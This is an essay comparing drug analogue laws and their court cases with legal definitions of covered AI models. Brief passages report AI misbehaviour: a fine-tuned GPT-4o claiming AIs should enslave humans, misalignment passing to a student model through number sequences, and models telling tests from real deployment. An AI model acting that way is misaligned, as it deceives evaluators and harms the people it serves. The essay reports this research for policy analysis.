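# Defining which AI models a law covers: similarity, capability and the lessons of drug analogue laws

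## Defining a thing by what it is made of and by what it does

Legislators who restrict a dangerous product have to define it in a way that also covers products that do not exist yet. If they name only known products, a seller can alter one slightly and offer something the law does not cover. Drug legislators have faced this problem for decades. Legislators who restrict artificial intelligence (AI) models face it now, because anyone with a copy of a model can alter it, often cheaply. How much they can learn from drug laws depends on whether a model resembles a molecule in the ways that matter to a definition.

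The nitazenes, a family of synthetic opioids, show how sellers replace a drug once governments control it. Chemists developed them as painkillers in the 1950s, but no company ever marketed one. Two of them came under international control in 1961. Drug users in Europe and the United States began taking a third, isotonitazene, around 2019. After governments controlled it, sellers moved to metonitazene in 2020 and then to protonitazene, according to *Comparison of the Metabolic Profiles Associated with Protonitazene and Protonitazepyne*. In *Understanding Europe's drug situation in 2026* (2026), the European Union Drugs Agency describes the same pattern across the whole market and calls it a "reactive replacement strategy". Euronews (2026) reported that the agency had found 50 new drugs in 2025 and was monitoring more than 1,000. Many of these are designer drugs, which *Pharmacological affinity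 fingerprints derived from bioactivity data* (He, 2022) defines as slight modifications of controlled substances that mimic their effects and bypass legislation.

### Four kinds of rule

The simplest rule is a list. A court applying one only has to identify the compound. *Pharmacology of newly identified nitazene variants reveals structural determinants of affinity* reports that by late 2024 the US Drug Enforcement Administration had put 12 nitazenes in Schedule I, the strictest US category. But *Collaborative harm reduction efforts lead to the first detection of 5-cyano isotodesnitazene* counts 30 nitazenes in recent reports to an international early-warning system, so a list of 12 would omit at least 18 of them.

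A structural test classifies a thing by what it is made of. The US Analogue Act of 1986, as quoted in *Forensic Mass Spectrometry*, extends drug controls to compounds "substantially similar" to a scheduled drug. The law treats such a compound, called an analogue, as a listed drug even though no schedule lists it. For an AI model, the corresponding features would be its design, its size or the numbers inside it.

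A functional test defines a thing by what it does. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, defined a class of AI models partly by whether they could make it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, set out that definition in a report on downloadable models. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from exploiting the ability.

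Finally, a descent test defines a thing by where it came from. New York's RAISE Act covers certain large models. *Beyond FLOPs*, by the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, points out that the act also covers models that a developer trains by distillation from those, meaning on their outputs. Drug law has little use for descent, since a molecule of fentanyl is the same whoever made it and whatever the ingredients. Descent suits AI models much better, because developers routinely build them from earlier models.

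Any of these rules can cover too much or too little. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, calls a definition over-inclusive if it includes cases that need no regulation given the law's objective, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases it should include. Over-inclusion violates proportionality, the principle that a law should do no more than its purpose requires, while under-inclusion makes the law ineffective. Schuett adds that a definition should be precise, rely on information people normally have, and remain usable as technology advances. In the United States, a court may strike down a statute as unconstitutionally vague if people "must necessarily guess at its meaning".

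These demands conflict. A precise list goes out of date, while a broad test of similarity, which lasts longer, gives less warning of what it forbids. In *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for legislators, Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026) therefore assume that no single definition of AI is correct, and compare what each wording captures and leaves out.

### Structure and effect in molecules

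A structural test is only as good as the link between structure and effect. Chemists who search for new medicines rely on that link every day. They call it the similarity-property principle, which *Activity-relevant similarity values for fingerprints and implications for similarity searching* states as "similar compounds should have similar properties". To apply it they convert each molecule into a fingerprint, a string of ones and zeros that records which chemical features the molecule has, and compare fingerprints with the Tanimoto coefficient:

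Tc = c / (a + b − c)

Here a and b are the numbers of features in the two molecules, and c is the number they share. Identical fingerprints score 1, and fingerprints with nothing in common score 0. The score alone does not settle whether two molecules are similar. Stumpfe, Hu and Bajorath (2020), in *Advances in exploring activity cliffs*, explain that the score depends on which fingerprint the chemist picks, and that no cut-off applies generally.

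An activity cliff is a pair of similar molecules that act on the same target with very different potency, usually at least 100-fold. In one survey of a public database, 5.1% of 624,420 similar pairs formed cliffs. That low share seems to favour a structural test, but a third of the compounds belonged to at least one cliff. The survey also compared only active compounds, so it doesn't show how often a close relative of an active compound is active at all. *A computational and machine learning approach to identify GPR40-targeting agonists* cites research by Martin and colleagues that put the chance at 30% for compounds with a similarity score of 0.85 or more. That is far better than picking compounds at random, but it would be a weak basis for a conviction.

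A small change to an opioid's structure can produce a drug that blocks opioid effects. Morphine has a methyl group, one carbon atom with its hydrogens, attached to its nitrogen atom. Replacing it with an allyl group, which has three carbons, gives nalorphine, a drug that blocks morphine's main effects. *Recent Chemical and Pharmacological Developments on 14-Oxygenated-N-methylmorphinan-6-ones* dates nalorphine's synthesis to 1942 and describes it as the first drug that doctors used to treat opioid overdose. The same replacement turns the painkiller oxymorphone into naloxone, now the standard antidote. A test based only on structure could well classify naloxone as an analogue of the drugs it counteracts.

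Even moving one group of atoms to the neighbouring position on a ring can change a compound's potency more than 100-fold, as Wang, Irvin and colleagues (2020) found in *The Intriguing Effects of Substituents in the N-Phenethyl Moiety of Norhydromorphone*. Both versions activated the opioid receptor in that laboratory test, but in another of their tests, one activated it and the other blocked it. A functional test is therefore difficult too, because somebody has to choose the measurement. *Novel 2-Benzylbenzimidazole Opioids* reports that the potency rankings of nitazenes also vary with the experiment and are best treated as approximations.

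Similar molecules usually act alike, but a definition based on structure can still miss drugs, because many molecules that act alike have different structures. Morphine, fentanyl and the nitazenes belong to three chemically distinct groups, yet *Nitazenes* and *Pharmacological Investigations of N-Substituent Variation in Morphine and Oxymorphone* together trace the main effects of all three to one receptor. A rule against everything resembling fentanyl would not cover a nitazene. In *Beyond Tanimoto*, Schottlender, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that 60% of the compound pairs with similar activity in the same public database scored below 0.30 on the Tanimoto coefficient. That figure somewhat overstates the gap for a drug law, because the lists of banned drugs are long and a new compound escapes only if it resembles none of them.

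### What an AI model is made of

The models at issue are neural networks, which consist of layers of connected simple calculating units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network makes fewer mistakes on its training data, and the weights hold what the model has learned. The architecture is the network's general design, which sets the number and width of its layers and how information passes between them. Most leading models share one broad architecture, the transformer, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as helping a model focus on the most relevant parts of its input.

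Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that the training takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, a measure of a computer's speed.) A common rule of thumb for a transformer is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

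Developers usually train models in stages. Pre-training on a large dataset gives the model its general abilities, and fine-tuning then adjusts it using a smaller, more carefully chosen one. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, note that both stages use the same underlying operations and differ only in the number of operations, the data and the effect. A legislator who wants to treat fine-tuning separately therefore has to stipulate the boundary between the two.

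In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, until the student has similar abilities. The developer does not need the teacher's weights. Many companies keep their weights private and let customers use a model only through the company's own computers, but customers still see the outputs. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that developers cannot recall such a model after release and that users can remove its safeguards more easily.

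### Structure and capability in models

Architecture is a poor guide to capability. An untrained network has its full architecture but no ability, and trained models of the same design can differ. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for two versions of the Chinese model Qwen2.5 with exactly the same number of weights, about 7.6 billion. On a set of school-level word problems, the general version scored 88.2% and the version specialised for mathematics scored 65.5%. On a much harder competition, the general version scored 3.3% and the mathematics version 13.3%. Nobody could have learned of these differences from the architecture, and which version is more capable depends on the test.

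A test that compared the weights themselves would seem more promising, since the weights do determine what a model computes. The trouble is that very small changes can have large effects. Many developers fine-tune with a method called LoRA, which leaves each original table of weights W frozen and adds a correction to it. In the notation of *How Low Can You Go* (2026):

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

B and A are two thin tables of new numbers, r is the length of their shorter side, and α sets the size of the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. With r = 8, the developer trains only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Morris and colleagues trained only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, by rewarding the general Qwen model for correct answers. Its score on the word problems rose from 76% to 91%.

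The headline gain needs care because elsewhere in the paper the untrained model starts from 88.2%, a figure taken from earlier work, which leaves little room to improve. Results on six harder benchmarks are more informative. Training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%. The authors also cite evidence that this sort of training mostly amplifies abilities a model already has. That may not matter much for a legal definition, since a functional test would still give different results before and after training.

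The experiment poses a more awkward problem for a structural test. The 13 numbers feed into fixed random tables, which turn them into slight shifts across a great many weights. One could accurately report either that almost nothing changed (26 bytes) or that a large part of the model changed slightly. Anyone drafting a statute that referred to "substantially the same weights" would have to choose between these descriptions, much as a chemist has to choose a fingerprint to compare molecules.

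Fine-tuning can also change how a model tends to behave. For *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as assertions that AIs should enslave humans, to 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions. The original model gave none, and similar training on secure code did not have this effect. The study measured conduct more than ability. A model can be able to do something and still refuse, so a functional test has to specify which of the two it measures.

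Distillation produces the opposite mismatch, in which models with different structures behave alike. A student can have a different architecture and number of weights from its teacher, so that their weights cannot be compared one by one. It can still acquire much of the teacher's ability, and Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for a saving of up to about tenfold in compute when developers reuse models in such ways. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* shows that a student can also pick up a trait that is not apparent in the teacher's outputs. In one experiment, a student trained only on number sequences from a misaligned teacher became misaligned itself, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations. This effect depends on teacher and student starting from the same or closely matched models, however, so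 the experiment does not show that traits pass this way between unrelated ones.

In both fields, similar structures can have different effects, and different structures can have similar effects. In chemistry, structure still predicts effect more often than not, but the inner workings of AI models remain poorly understood, and no one can reliably tell what a model can do from its weights. Capability is also hard to measure directly. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that test results before release do not reliably predict what a model can do in real use, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real deployment.

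### Training compute as a proxy

Many AI rules define the models they cover by training compute, with thresholds such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, rather than by structure or function. Training compute measures the effort that went into making a model. Two models with the same architecture and size can be trained with very different amounts of it. A comparable drug law would restrict any compound that took more than a set number of laboratory hours to synthesize.

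That would be absurd for drugs, but it is less absurd for models because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's performance improves predictably as developers add compute, data and weights. Compute is also a convenient proxy, partly because regulators can quantify and detect it, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). A developer can estimate it in advance, so, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes, a threshold can trigger a risk assessment before training starts, when there is no capability yet to test. One California bill, which the governor later vetoed, shows the appeal of measurable figures. A draft covered models with "similar or greater performance" to one trained above a set amount of compute, and Pistillo and Villalobos record that the final text replaced this with fixed figures for compute and cost.

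Training compute has become a weaker proxy for capability, however. The *International AI Safety Report* attributes recent gains increasingly to techniques applied after initial training and to extra compute at the time of use, known as inference compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed existing threshold regimes and found that none attaches any obligation to inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes an imperfect fix, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that governments rely on developers' reports of training compute and have no independent technical means of verifying them. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn conclude that compute rules will always be both over- and under-inclusive.

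That is probably right, but it is not a decisive objection, since the same is true of every test so far. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats any threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what someone can measure, and *Beyond Training* still recommends compute as a first screen. The practical question for each of the drug and AI rules is therefore whether its definition covers near-copies that are as dangerous as the restricted original and leaves out the harmless ones.

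## The US Analogue Act and the test of "substantially similar"

The US Controlled Substances Act lists drugs in five schedules, and Schedule I holds those that the government considers most dangerous and that have no accepted medical use. Sellers can switch to new drugs faster than the Attorney General can add them to a schedule, so Congress passed the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act, or Analogue Act, in 1986. The Analogue Act combines a test of a drug's chemical structure with a test of its effects, and the structural test has caused much of the difficulty in court.

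### The definition and its disputed "or"

Judge Collins (2023), in *USA v. Galecki*, quotes the Act's two main provisions. The definition, in section 802(32) of title 21 of the US Code, allows a few exceptions and otherwise covers any substance that meets these clauses:

- (i) its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II;
- (ii) its effect on the central nervous system, whether stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic, is "substantially similar to or greater than" that of a drug in Schedule I or II; or
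- (iii) a particular person represents it as having such an effect, or intends it to have one.

Section 813 treats an analogue as a Schedule I drug under federal law to the extent that someone intends it for human consumption. This applies even if the drug it resembles is in Schedule II, so an unlisted analogue of a prescription painkiller falls into a stricter category than the painkiller. The human consumption condition protects the ordinary trade in industrial chemicals, and it is also why sellers print "not for human consumption" on packets of drugs.

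Clause (ii) sets only a lower limit, so a compound stronger than the listed drug still counts. The draft California bill on AI models with "similar or greater performance" had the same form. Clause (iii) depends on the seller as much as on the substance. If one person sells a powder as a stimulant and another sells it as plant food, the powder may satisfy the clause in the first sale but not in the second.

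Because "or" stands between the last two clauses, the definition could be read as making any one of the three enough. Most courts have instead required clause (i) together with either (ii) or (iii), so prosecutors must prove both a similar structure and a similar effect, real or claimed. Collins lists five federal appeals courts that take this view. According to *United States v. Roberts*, a 2004 decision of the Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, the trial judge found the grammar inconclusive because "which" at the start of clauses (ii) and (iii) might refer to either the "substance" or its "chemical structure". The judge turned to the Act's purpose and history, and concluded that Congress wanted both tests. An early Fifth Circuit decision stated the opposite rule without discussion. The government now accepts that it has to prove both, and the US Supreme Court has assumed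 so without deciding the point.

Whether the law requires similar effect, similar structure or both determines which drugs it covers. If effect alone were enough, a nitazene would be an analogue of fentanyl despite its different structure, and so would any other unlisted substance with a comparable depressant effect. If structure alone were enough, the overdose antidote naloxone could be an analogue of oxymorphone, unless an exception applied. Requiring both tests excludes naloxone, because it lacks the effect. But it also means that a new drug is not covered if its structure is unlike that of any scheduled drug, however dangerous it is. The Second Circuit also noted a constitutional advantage of requiring both, which is that proof of effect restrains prosecutors only if they must supply it in addition to proof of structure.

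### Forbes and Roberts

The rule against vague laws comes from the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. A criminal law must give ordinary people a fair chance to know what it forbids, and it must give police, prosecutors and juries enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. A defendant can argue that a law is vague in every case, or just that it is vague as applied to the facts at hand. Defendants challenging the Analogue Act have usually made the narrower argument, about a single compound.

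One of the earliest vagueness challenges to the Act succeeded in *United States v. Forbes* (1992), where chemists on both sides disagreed in a federal trial court in Colorado about whether an unlisted compound had a structure similar to that of a listed drug. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Felman, Yanes and Breslow, 2024), filed by defence lawyers in a later case, quotes the court's reasoning that "reputable scientists in this field disagree even on the methodology". A defendant therefore could not determine in advance whether selling the compound was a crime, and the court held the Act void for vagueness as applied to it. The Act stayed in force for every other compound, and a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts.

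A similar argument failed on appeal in *Roberts*. Prosecutors had charged two men with distributing 1,4-butanediol for human consumption, partly through a health food store in New York City. The compound is an industrial solvent that also induces deep sleep. The government called it an analogue of GHB, a drug that Congress had put in Schedule I in 2000. Two chemistry professors testified for the defence, and a chemist from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) testified for the government.

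The three agreed on nearly all the facts. Replacing one oxygen atom in GHB with two hydrogen atoms gives 1,4-butanediol. This changes a functional group, a part of the molecule especially important to its properties, and turns an acid into an alcohol with different reactivity and melting and boiling points. The two molecules look almost the same on a flat diagram, but in three dimensions the four-carbon chain of 1,4-butanediol is straight, while that of GHB folds over on itself. They also give significantly different results under nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a technique chemists use to classify compounds. The body converts 1,4-butanediol into GHB in two steps.

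They disputed whether all this amounted to substantial similarity in structure. The professors argued that chemists place acids and alcohols in fundamentally different categories, and they relied on the difference in shape and the NMR results. The DEA's chemist replied that functional groups concern a molecule's properties and reactivity rather than its structure, and emphasised the flat diagrams. The trial judge dismissed the charges, reasoning that if scientists could not agree on a method, an ordinary person could not know what the law meant. He was also concerned about arbitrary enforcement, because the government had prosecuted nobody over ten natural substances chemically related to GHB.

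The Second Circuit reinstated them, though it did not adopt either of the government's main arguments alone. The first was that a two-atom difference on a diagram was enough to show substantial similarity. The judges doubted this because in another case a change of one or two atoms might transform the compound's relevant characteristics, as happens with activity cliffs. The second was that conversion into GHB was enough. The judges were unsure about that too, since a compound that has already become GHB in the body is identical to the controlled drug, not similar to it. But the two facts together satisfied them, because the conversion showed that the likeness on paper was "of a material and relevant sort".

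The court insisted that this did not merge the structural test with the functional one, since a compound might, for example, turn into a controlled drug in amounts too small to have any effect. The distinction is fair, but the ruling still uses what happens to a molecule in the body to decide which structural similarities count. The court's description of GHB and 1,4-butanediol as "relatively complex molecules" that differ by only two atoms is less convincing. GHB has 15 atoms and 1,4-butanediol has 16, compared with 40 in morphine, so the change affects a fairly large share of the molecule.

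The judges accepted that expert disagreement might be relevant where a compound did not so obviously fall within the definition. In a footnote, they called it "perhaps unfortunate" that Congress had not chosen to list the known analogues itself and authorise an official to extend the list, which would have given the public clear notice.

### What a seller has to know

The next major dispute concerned the defendant's state of mind. Stephen McFadden supplied a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia, with "bath salts", a trade name for recreational drugs with effects like those of cocaine or methamphetamine. He argued that he had not known the law controlled them. The trial judge told the jury that it was enough if he had knowingly distributed a substance with the relevant effect and intended people to consume it. The jury convicted him on all nine counts, and the Fourth Circuit upheld the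 verdict.

In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the instruction had left something out. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew he was dealing with "a controlled substance". They can do so in either of two ways:

- by showing he knew that the substance was controlled, whether through a schedule or through the Analogue Act, even if he did not know which substance it was;
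- by showing he knew which analogue he was dealing with, even if he did not know that the law treated it as controlled.

A dealer has the required knowledge if he knows that the white powder he is selling is on the schedules, even if he does not know what it is. He also has it if he knows that he is selling heroin but does not know that heroin is illegal, because ignorance of the law is usually no defence. For the same reason, a person can be guilty without knowing that the Analogue Act exists.

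The Court adopted neither party's position. The government argued that it was enough for the defendant to know the substance was illegal or regulated under some law, but the Court replied that many regulated substances are not controlled drugs. McFadden argued that prosecutors must always prove the defendant knew the characteristics that made the substance an analogue. The Court rejected that too, set aside the Fourth Circuit's judgment, and told that court to decide whether the faulty jury instruction had made any difference.

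Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result but objected to the idea that knowing a drug's identity is enough. He argued that the statute requires a person to know that the substance is controlled. The difference hardly matters with heroin, since anyone who knows a substance is heroin almost certainly knows it is illegal. But it can matter with less familiar drugs. Dextromethorphan and hydrocodone are both cough suppressants that some people take recreationally, and only hydrocodone is controlled, so someone could know which drug they had without knowing whether it was controlled. Roberts compared the offence to receiving stolen property, where not knowing that the goods were stolen is a defence but not knowing the law is not. He added that the majority's remarks on this point were unnecessary to its decision and should not bind later courts.

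His objection has more force for analogues than for listed drugs, because the majority described the required knowledge in two ways. In one passage the defendant must know "the specific analogue he was dealing with", and in another he must know "the specific features" that make it an analogue. A person can know a compound's name, and even its full diagram, without having any opinion on whether its structure is substantially similar to a listed drug's. The requirement is easy to meet if knowing the name is enough, but much harder if the person must also recognise the similarity.

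Later in 2015, the Tenth Circuit rejected a jury instruction in *United States v. Makkar*. The trial judge had told jurors that if the defendants knew a drug had a similar effect to a controlled substance, they could infer that the defendants also knew its structure was similar. Judge Gorsuch, now on the Supreme Court, found this plainly wrong because a shared effect gives no rational basis for inferring a similar structure. Compounds with different structures often act on the same receptor.

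### The XLR-11 cases

The fullest test of the structural clause was the case against Zencense, a company that Benjamin Galecki and Burton Ritchie ran from Florida. It sold "spice", plant material treated with a synthetic cannabinoid, a compound that acts on the same receptors as the active ingredient of cannabis. Manufacturers first used JWH-018. When the government moved to put JWH-018 in Schedule I in March 2011, they switched to AM-2201, and when AM-2201 was about to follow in July 2012, many switched to XLR-11. A Zencense saleswoman testified that "we were just staying one step ahead of legality". Federal agents raided the company's Nevada warehouse on 25 July 2012, about ten months before the government listed XLR-11, so prosecutors had to prove that XLR-11 was an analogue of JWH-018.

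XLR-11 and JWH-018 share a central part called an acylindole core but differ in two places. XLR-11 has a fluorine atom at the end of its tail where JWH-018 has hydrogen, and it has a small ring with four methyl groups (tetramethylcyclopropyl) in place of JWH-018's larger, flat double ring (naphthyl). At the Nevada trial, the government's chemist, Gregory Endres, testified that neither change was significant. He said that the naphthyl group can help a molecule bind to its target, but that cannabinoid receptors do not require it. A pharmacologist, Jordan Trecki, then testified that the changes had not produced an activity cliff and had made the drug stronger.

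For the defence, Gregory Dudley, who chairs the chemistry department at West Virginia University, called the replacement of the naphthyl group a significant change that the chemical literature had described as "ground breaking". Arthur Berrier, a former senior chemist at the DEA, also thought the structures were substantially different and had told the agency so while he worked there. According to Felman and colleagues, who represented the defendants, both Endres and Dudley agreed that there is no objective scientific standard of substantial similarity. Endres said that he had applied his "own criteria" and that chemists could reasonably disagree with him. He also considered physical and chemical properties that the DEA's own chemists leave out. The government's reply to Felman and colleagues does not dispute this testimony, but it does dispute the conclusions they draw from it.

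Dudley testified that chemists have no agreed method for judging similarity, but also that they agree XLR-11 fails the test. Both can be true, since people can agree about a clear case without agreeing on a definition. In 2013 a federal judge in Wisconsin found that the overwhelming weight of scientific opinion was against treating XLR-11 as an analogue of JWH-018. But if some cases are clear, "substantially similar" has some meaning, and the defence's real complaint was that the jury had got a clear case wrong.

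The judge gave the jury little guidance, instructing it that "substantially similar" had only its everyday meaning. In closing argument, the prosecution told jurors that the question was for them and not for the chemists. They convicted Galecki and Ritchie on all the XLR-11 counts and acquitted them on two counts that concerned AM-2201. On structure alone that is surprising, because AM-2201 is closer to JWH-018 than XLR-11 is. It keeps JWH-018's naphthyl group and differs only by a fluorine atom. Juries do not give reasons, however, and the acquittals may have rested on something other than chemistry. Each man received 20 years in prison, the minimum sentence for a separate charge of running a continuing criminal enterprise.

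Another federal jury convicted the same two men in a separate prosecution. Agee recounts in *United States v. Benjamin Galecki* that they tried to compel defense testimony from a DEA chemist who disagreed with the agency's official view of XLR-11. A legal blog post, *US v. Galecki* (2019), reports that jurors in that trial first said they were "at an impasse on the issue of substantial similarity". They convicted after an Allen charge, an instruction that urges a deadlocked jury to keep trying for a verdict.

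In the Nevada case, the Ninth Circuit upheld the drug convictions in December 2023. Writing for the court, Judge Collins began with dictionary definitions and concluded that two structures are substantially similar if they share essential characteristics "to a large degree or in the main". Drawing on *Roberts*, he said one way to prove this is to show that the compounds share a significant core, meaning the same atoms joined by the same bonds, and that the remaining differences do not materially change the "relevant characteristics" of the substance. XLR-11 met this test because it had the acylindole core and, on the government's evidence, neither alteration stopped it from binding to the receptor.

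The court did reverse the convictions for mail and wire fraud, because prosecutors had not shown that the labels deceived any buyers, and it sent the case back for resentencing. The defendants asked the Supreme Court to declare the Act vague as applied to XLR-11. The Supreme Court's *Order List* (2024) for 12 November shows that the justices declined to hear the case, without comment. This leaves the lower court's decision in place but does not endorse its reasoning.

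### Whether effect and knowledge cure the vagueness

Courts have mostly answered the vagueness objection by reasoning that, even if "substantially similar" is imprecise, prosecutors must also prove a similar effect and a guilty state of mind, and these requirements narrow the law enough. In the government's reply to the XLR-11 petition, *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, Prelogar, Argentieri and Romano (2024) note that appeals courts have uniformly rejected vagueness challenges to the Act.

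Collins describes the effect requirement as an outer limit on the structural one. If a change that looks trivial on paper destroys a drug's effect, the compound is not an analogue. That is true, and it protects anyone who sells a harmless relative of a listed drug. It does not help sellers of compounds that work, which are the only ones spice manufacturers want to sell. XLR-11 worked, so the defendants' case depended on the structural question, which the effect requirement had not made any clearer. The limit also operates fully only if jurors use the same listed drug for both comparisons, as they did in this case, and the statute does not plainly require them to.

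A court can make it clearer whether two drugs have similar structures by also considering their effects, and the Ninth Circuit's test comes close to doing that. Felman and colleagues object that the test merges two separate requirements. They argue that the shared core in this case, an indole, is so common in medicinal chemistry that almost any drug containing one would now qualify if it had the right effect. This somewhat overstates the ruling, because the government's chemist relied on the larger acylindole core and Collins presented his test as one possible method among several. Prelogar and colleagues add that the court still required a common arrangement of atoms and bonds. But neither the court nor the government has indicated how large the core has to be, which is the first thing a chemist who wanted to stay within the law would need to know.

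The knowledge requirement is a better answer, at least for sellers like Galecki and Ritchie. Zencense sold its "potpourri", mostly to smoke shops, for more than 90 times the price of real potpourri. Its suppliers in China labelled shipments of XLR-11 as other chemicals, and it kept secret storage units in case the authorities seized its stock. Ritchie had explained to an employee what an analogue was. People who plan around a law in this way have a weak claim that it took them by surprise. Prelogar and colleagues quote an older Supreme Court decision in which the Court said that anyone who deliberately goes "perilously close to an area of proscribed conduct" accepts the risk of crossing the line.

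Yet most of this evidence concerns effect and concealment, and it shows more clearly that the defendants feared the police than what they believed about XLR-11. A seller might hide stock from officers because he thinks they will seize it wrongly. The defendants had taken advice from a lawyer, who would have testified that he told them XLR-11 was legal under the Act, and from a chemist, who would have testified that he told them its structure was not substantially similar to that of JWH-018. Both men were going to invoke their right not to incriminate themselves, the government refused them immunity, and the jury never heard from either. According to Felman and colleagues, the trial judge expressed "serious concerns" at sentencing, because people who sell an analogue may learn only from the verdict that it was illegal. The Seventh Circuit had made much the same point in 2005, when it said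 that a defendant cannot conclusively know a compound's status in advance.

How much warning the knowledge requirement gives depends on the question that *McFadden* left unclear. If a defendant must believe that the compound is controlled or that its structure is substantially similar, honest advice from a chemist is a good defence. The Act punishes only people who think they are breaking it. This is fair to them, but the Act then covers less than Congress probably intended. If a defendant need only know which compound they are selling, the requirement gives no warning about a compound whose status experts dispute. The Supreme Court seems to have seen the difficulty. It wrote, as quoted by Prelogar and colleagues, that if the similarity test is itself indeterminate, the stricter requirement that McFadden proposed "would do nothing to cure that infirmity".

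Several appeals courts have since treated *McFadden* as settling the vagueness question. Felman and colleagues call that a misreading, and they appear to be right, because the case was about what a defendant must know. The Court observed that a knowledge requirement alleviates concerns about vagueness, but it did not decide whether any concern remained.

The government also defends the phrase itself. Prelogar and colleagues point out that Congress often uses the word "similar" in criminal statutes, and that the American Chemical Society assured Congress in the 1980s that a substantially similar structure was "meaningful to scientists". They add that juries routinely choose between opposing experts on DNA or fingerprints. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because two fingerprint examiners may disagree about whether one finger left two prints, but the question has an answer and they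 agree on what would make it true. The chemists in the XLR-11 trial agreed about where every atom was but disagreed about whether to call the result similar. Felman and colleagues report that a group of independent scientists once tried to write a method for evaluating analogues and disbanded because its members could not agree on the criteria.

The Act is workable despite these problems. Most of its successful prosecutions have probably involved people who knew what sort of product they were selling, and the effect requirement excludes many legitimate compounds. But the Act achieves fairness largely by examining what the seller knew. It doesn't make clear whether a new molecule is covered, so it is least helpful to companies that want to comply.

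### Why one conviction does not settle the next case

Under the Act, whether a compound is an analogue is a question of fact that each jury decides anew. A guilty verdict establishes only that the prosecution proved its case against those defendants on that evidence. When a court of appeals upholds the verdict, it usually decides that a rational jury could have reached it, so another rational jury might still decide differently.

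Juries have reached different results over XLR-11. One jury convicted a defendant named Way on the theory that XLR-11, also called 5-F-UR-144, was an analogue of JWH-018 (Ninth Circuit, 2020). In Texas, prosecutors charged the owners of the Gas Pipe and the retailer itself, which had bought XLR-11 products from Zencense and sold them to the public. Felman and colleagues report that the jury there acquitted on every Analogue Act charge. These verdicts do not strictly contradict each other, because the Texas jury may have thought that XLR-11 was an analogue but that the retailers did not know it. Still, another seller could not have learned from all the cases whether XLR-11 was legal.

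An appeals court's reasoning can give more guidance than a verdict. After *Roberts*, for example, nobody in New York could safely assume that 1,4-butanediol was outside the Act, although the court decided only that the case could go to trial and that a jury could reasonably find against the defendants. According to Felman and colleagues, the government does not publish a list of the compounds it regards as analogues, so a seller cannot look up the official view before a prosecution begins.

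The government settled the status of XLR-11 by listing it in Schedule I on 16 May 2013. From that day, prosecutors no longer had to prove that it was substantially similar to a controlled substance. The courts took until November 2024 to resolve whether two men could have known in 2012 that it was illegal. By then the answer had little practical importance for anyone else, as Prelogar and colleagues argued when they asked the Supreme Court not to take the case.

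## The grey market in drugs where similarity is rarely enforced

Prosecutors can use the Analogue Act against a drug that no schedule lists, but they do so selectively. Shops and websites openly sell drugs that a jury might well find substantially similar to a listed one. Such a grey market can have three causes. The Act may not cover the product, proving in court that it does may be too expensive, or the authorities may be able to prove a case but choose to work on something else. A better definition would help with the first two causes but do little about the third.

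### How many drugs, and how much of them

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) counts new psychoactive substances (NPS) worldwide. These are mostly drugs that were outside the international drug treaties when they appeared. By 6 August 2026, 155 countries and territories had reported 1,525 of them (UNODC, 2026), up from 1,396 ten months earlier (UNODC, 2025). UNODC's *101 newly emerged NPS reported in 2024* (2025) describes signs that the number of substances first reported each year has increased since 2022, when it was at its lowest in a decade.

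These totals are cumulative, so they include drugs that have disappeared from the market and drugs that governments have since banned. UNODC estimates that a new substance stays on a national market for less than two years on average. According to EUDA's *European Drug Report 2026* (2026), only about 400 of the 1,050 substances the agency monitors turned up in seizures in 2024. The quantity EU authorities seized or recorded as imports still reached 55 tonnes, a record for the fifth year in a row.

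Five substances made up almost 90% of that weight. Four were cathinones, a family of stimulants, and the fifth was a cannabis-like drug called HHC. A short list of banned drugs could therefore cover most of the trade by weight, even though sellers have hundreds of compounds to choose from. But weight is a poor guide to danger. The 2024 seizures included only 7 kilograms of nitazenes, but these opioids can be hundreds of times more potent than heroin.

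HHC is a semi-synthetic cannabinoid, a chemically modified form of a compound in the cannabis plant. European authorities first reported a drug of this kind in 2022 and had identified 40 by the end of 2025. Vape shops, convenience stores and vending machines sell them in sweets and vapes. HHC came under international control in December 2025, and close relatives such as HHC-P are now on sale as replacements. A court applying the American test might well call HHC an analogue of THC, the main active ingredient of cannabis, since their structures differ by only two hydrogen atoms and their effects seem alike. But European governments rely mainly on lists and class descriptions, and in the United States the status of such products also depends on separate rules for hemp.

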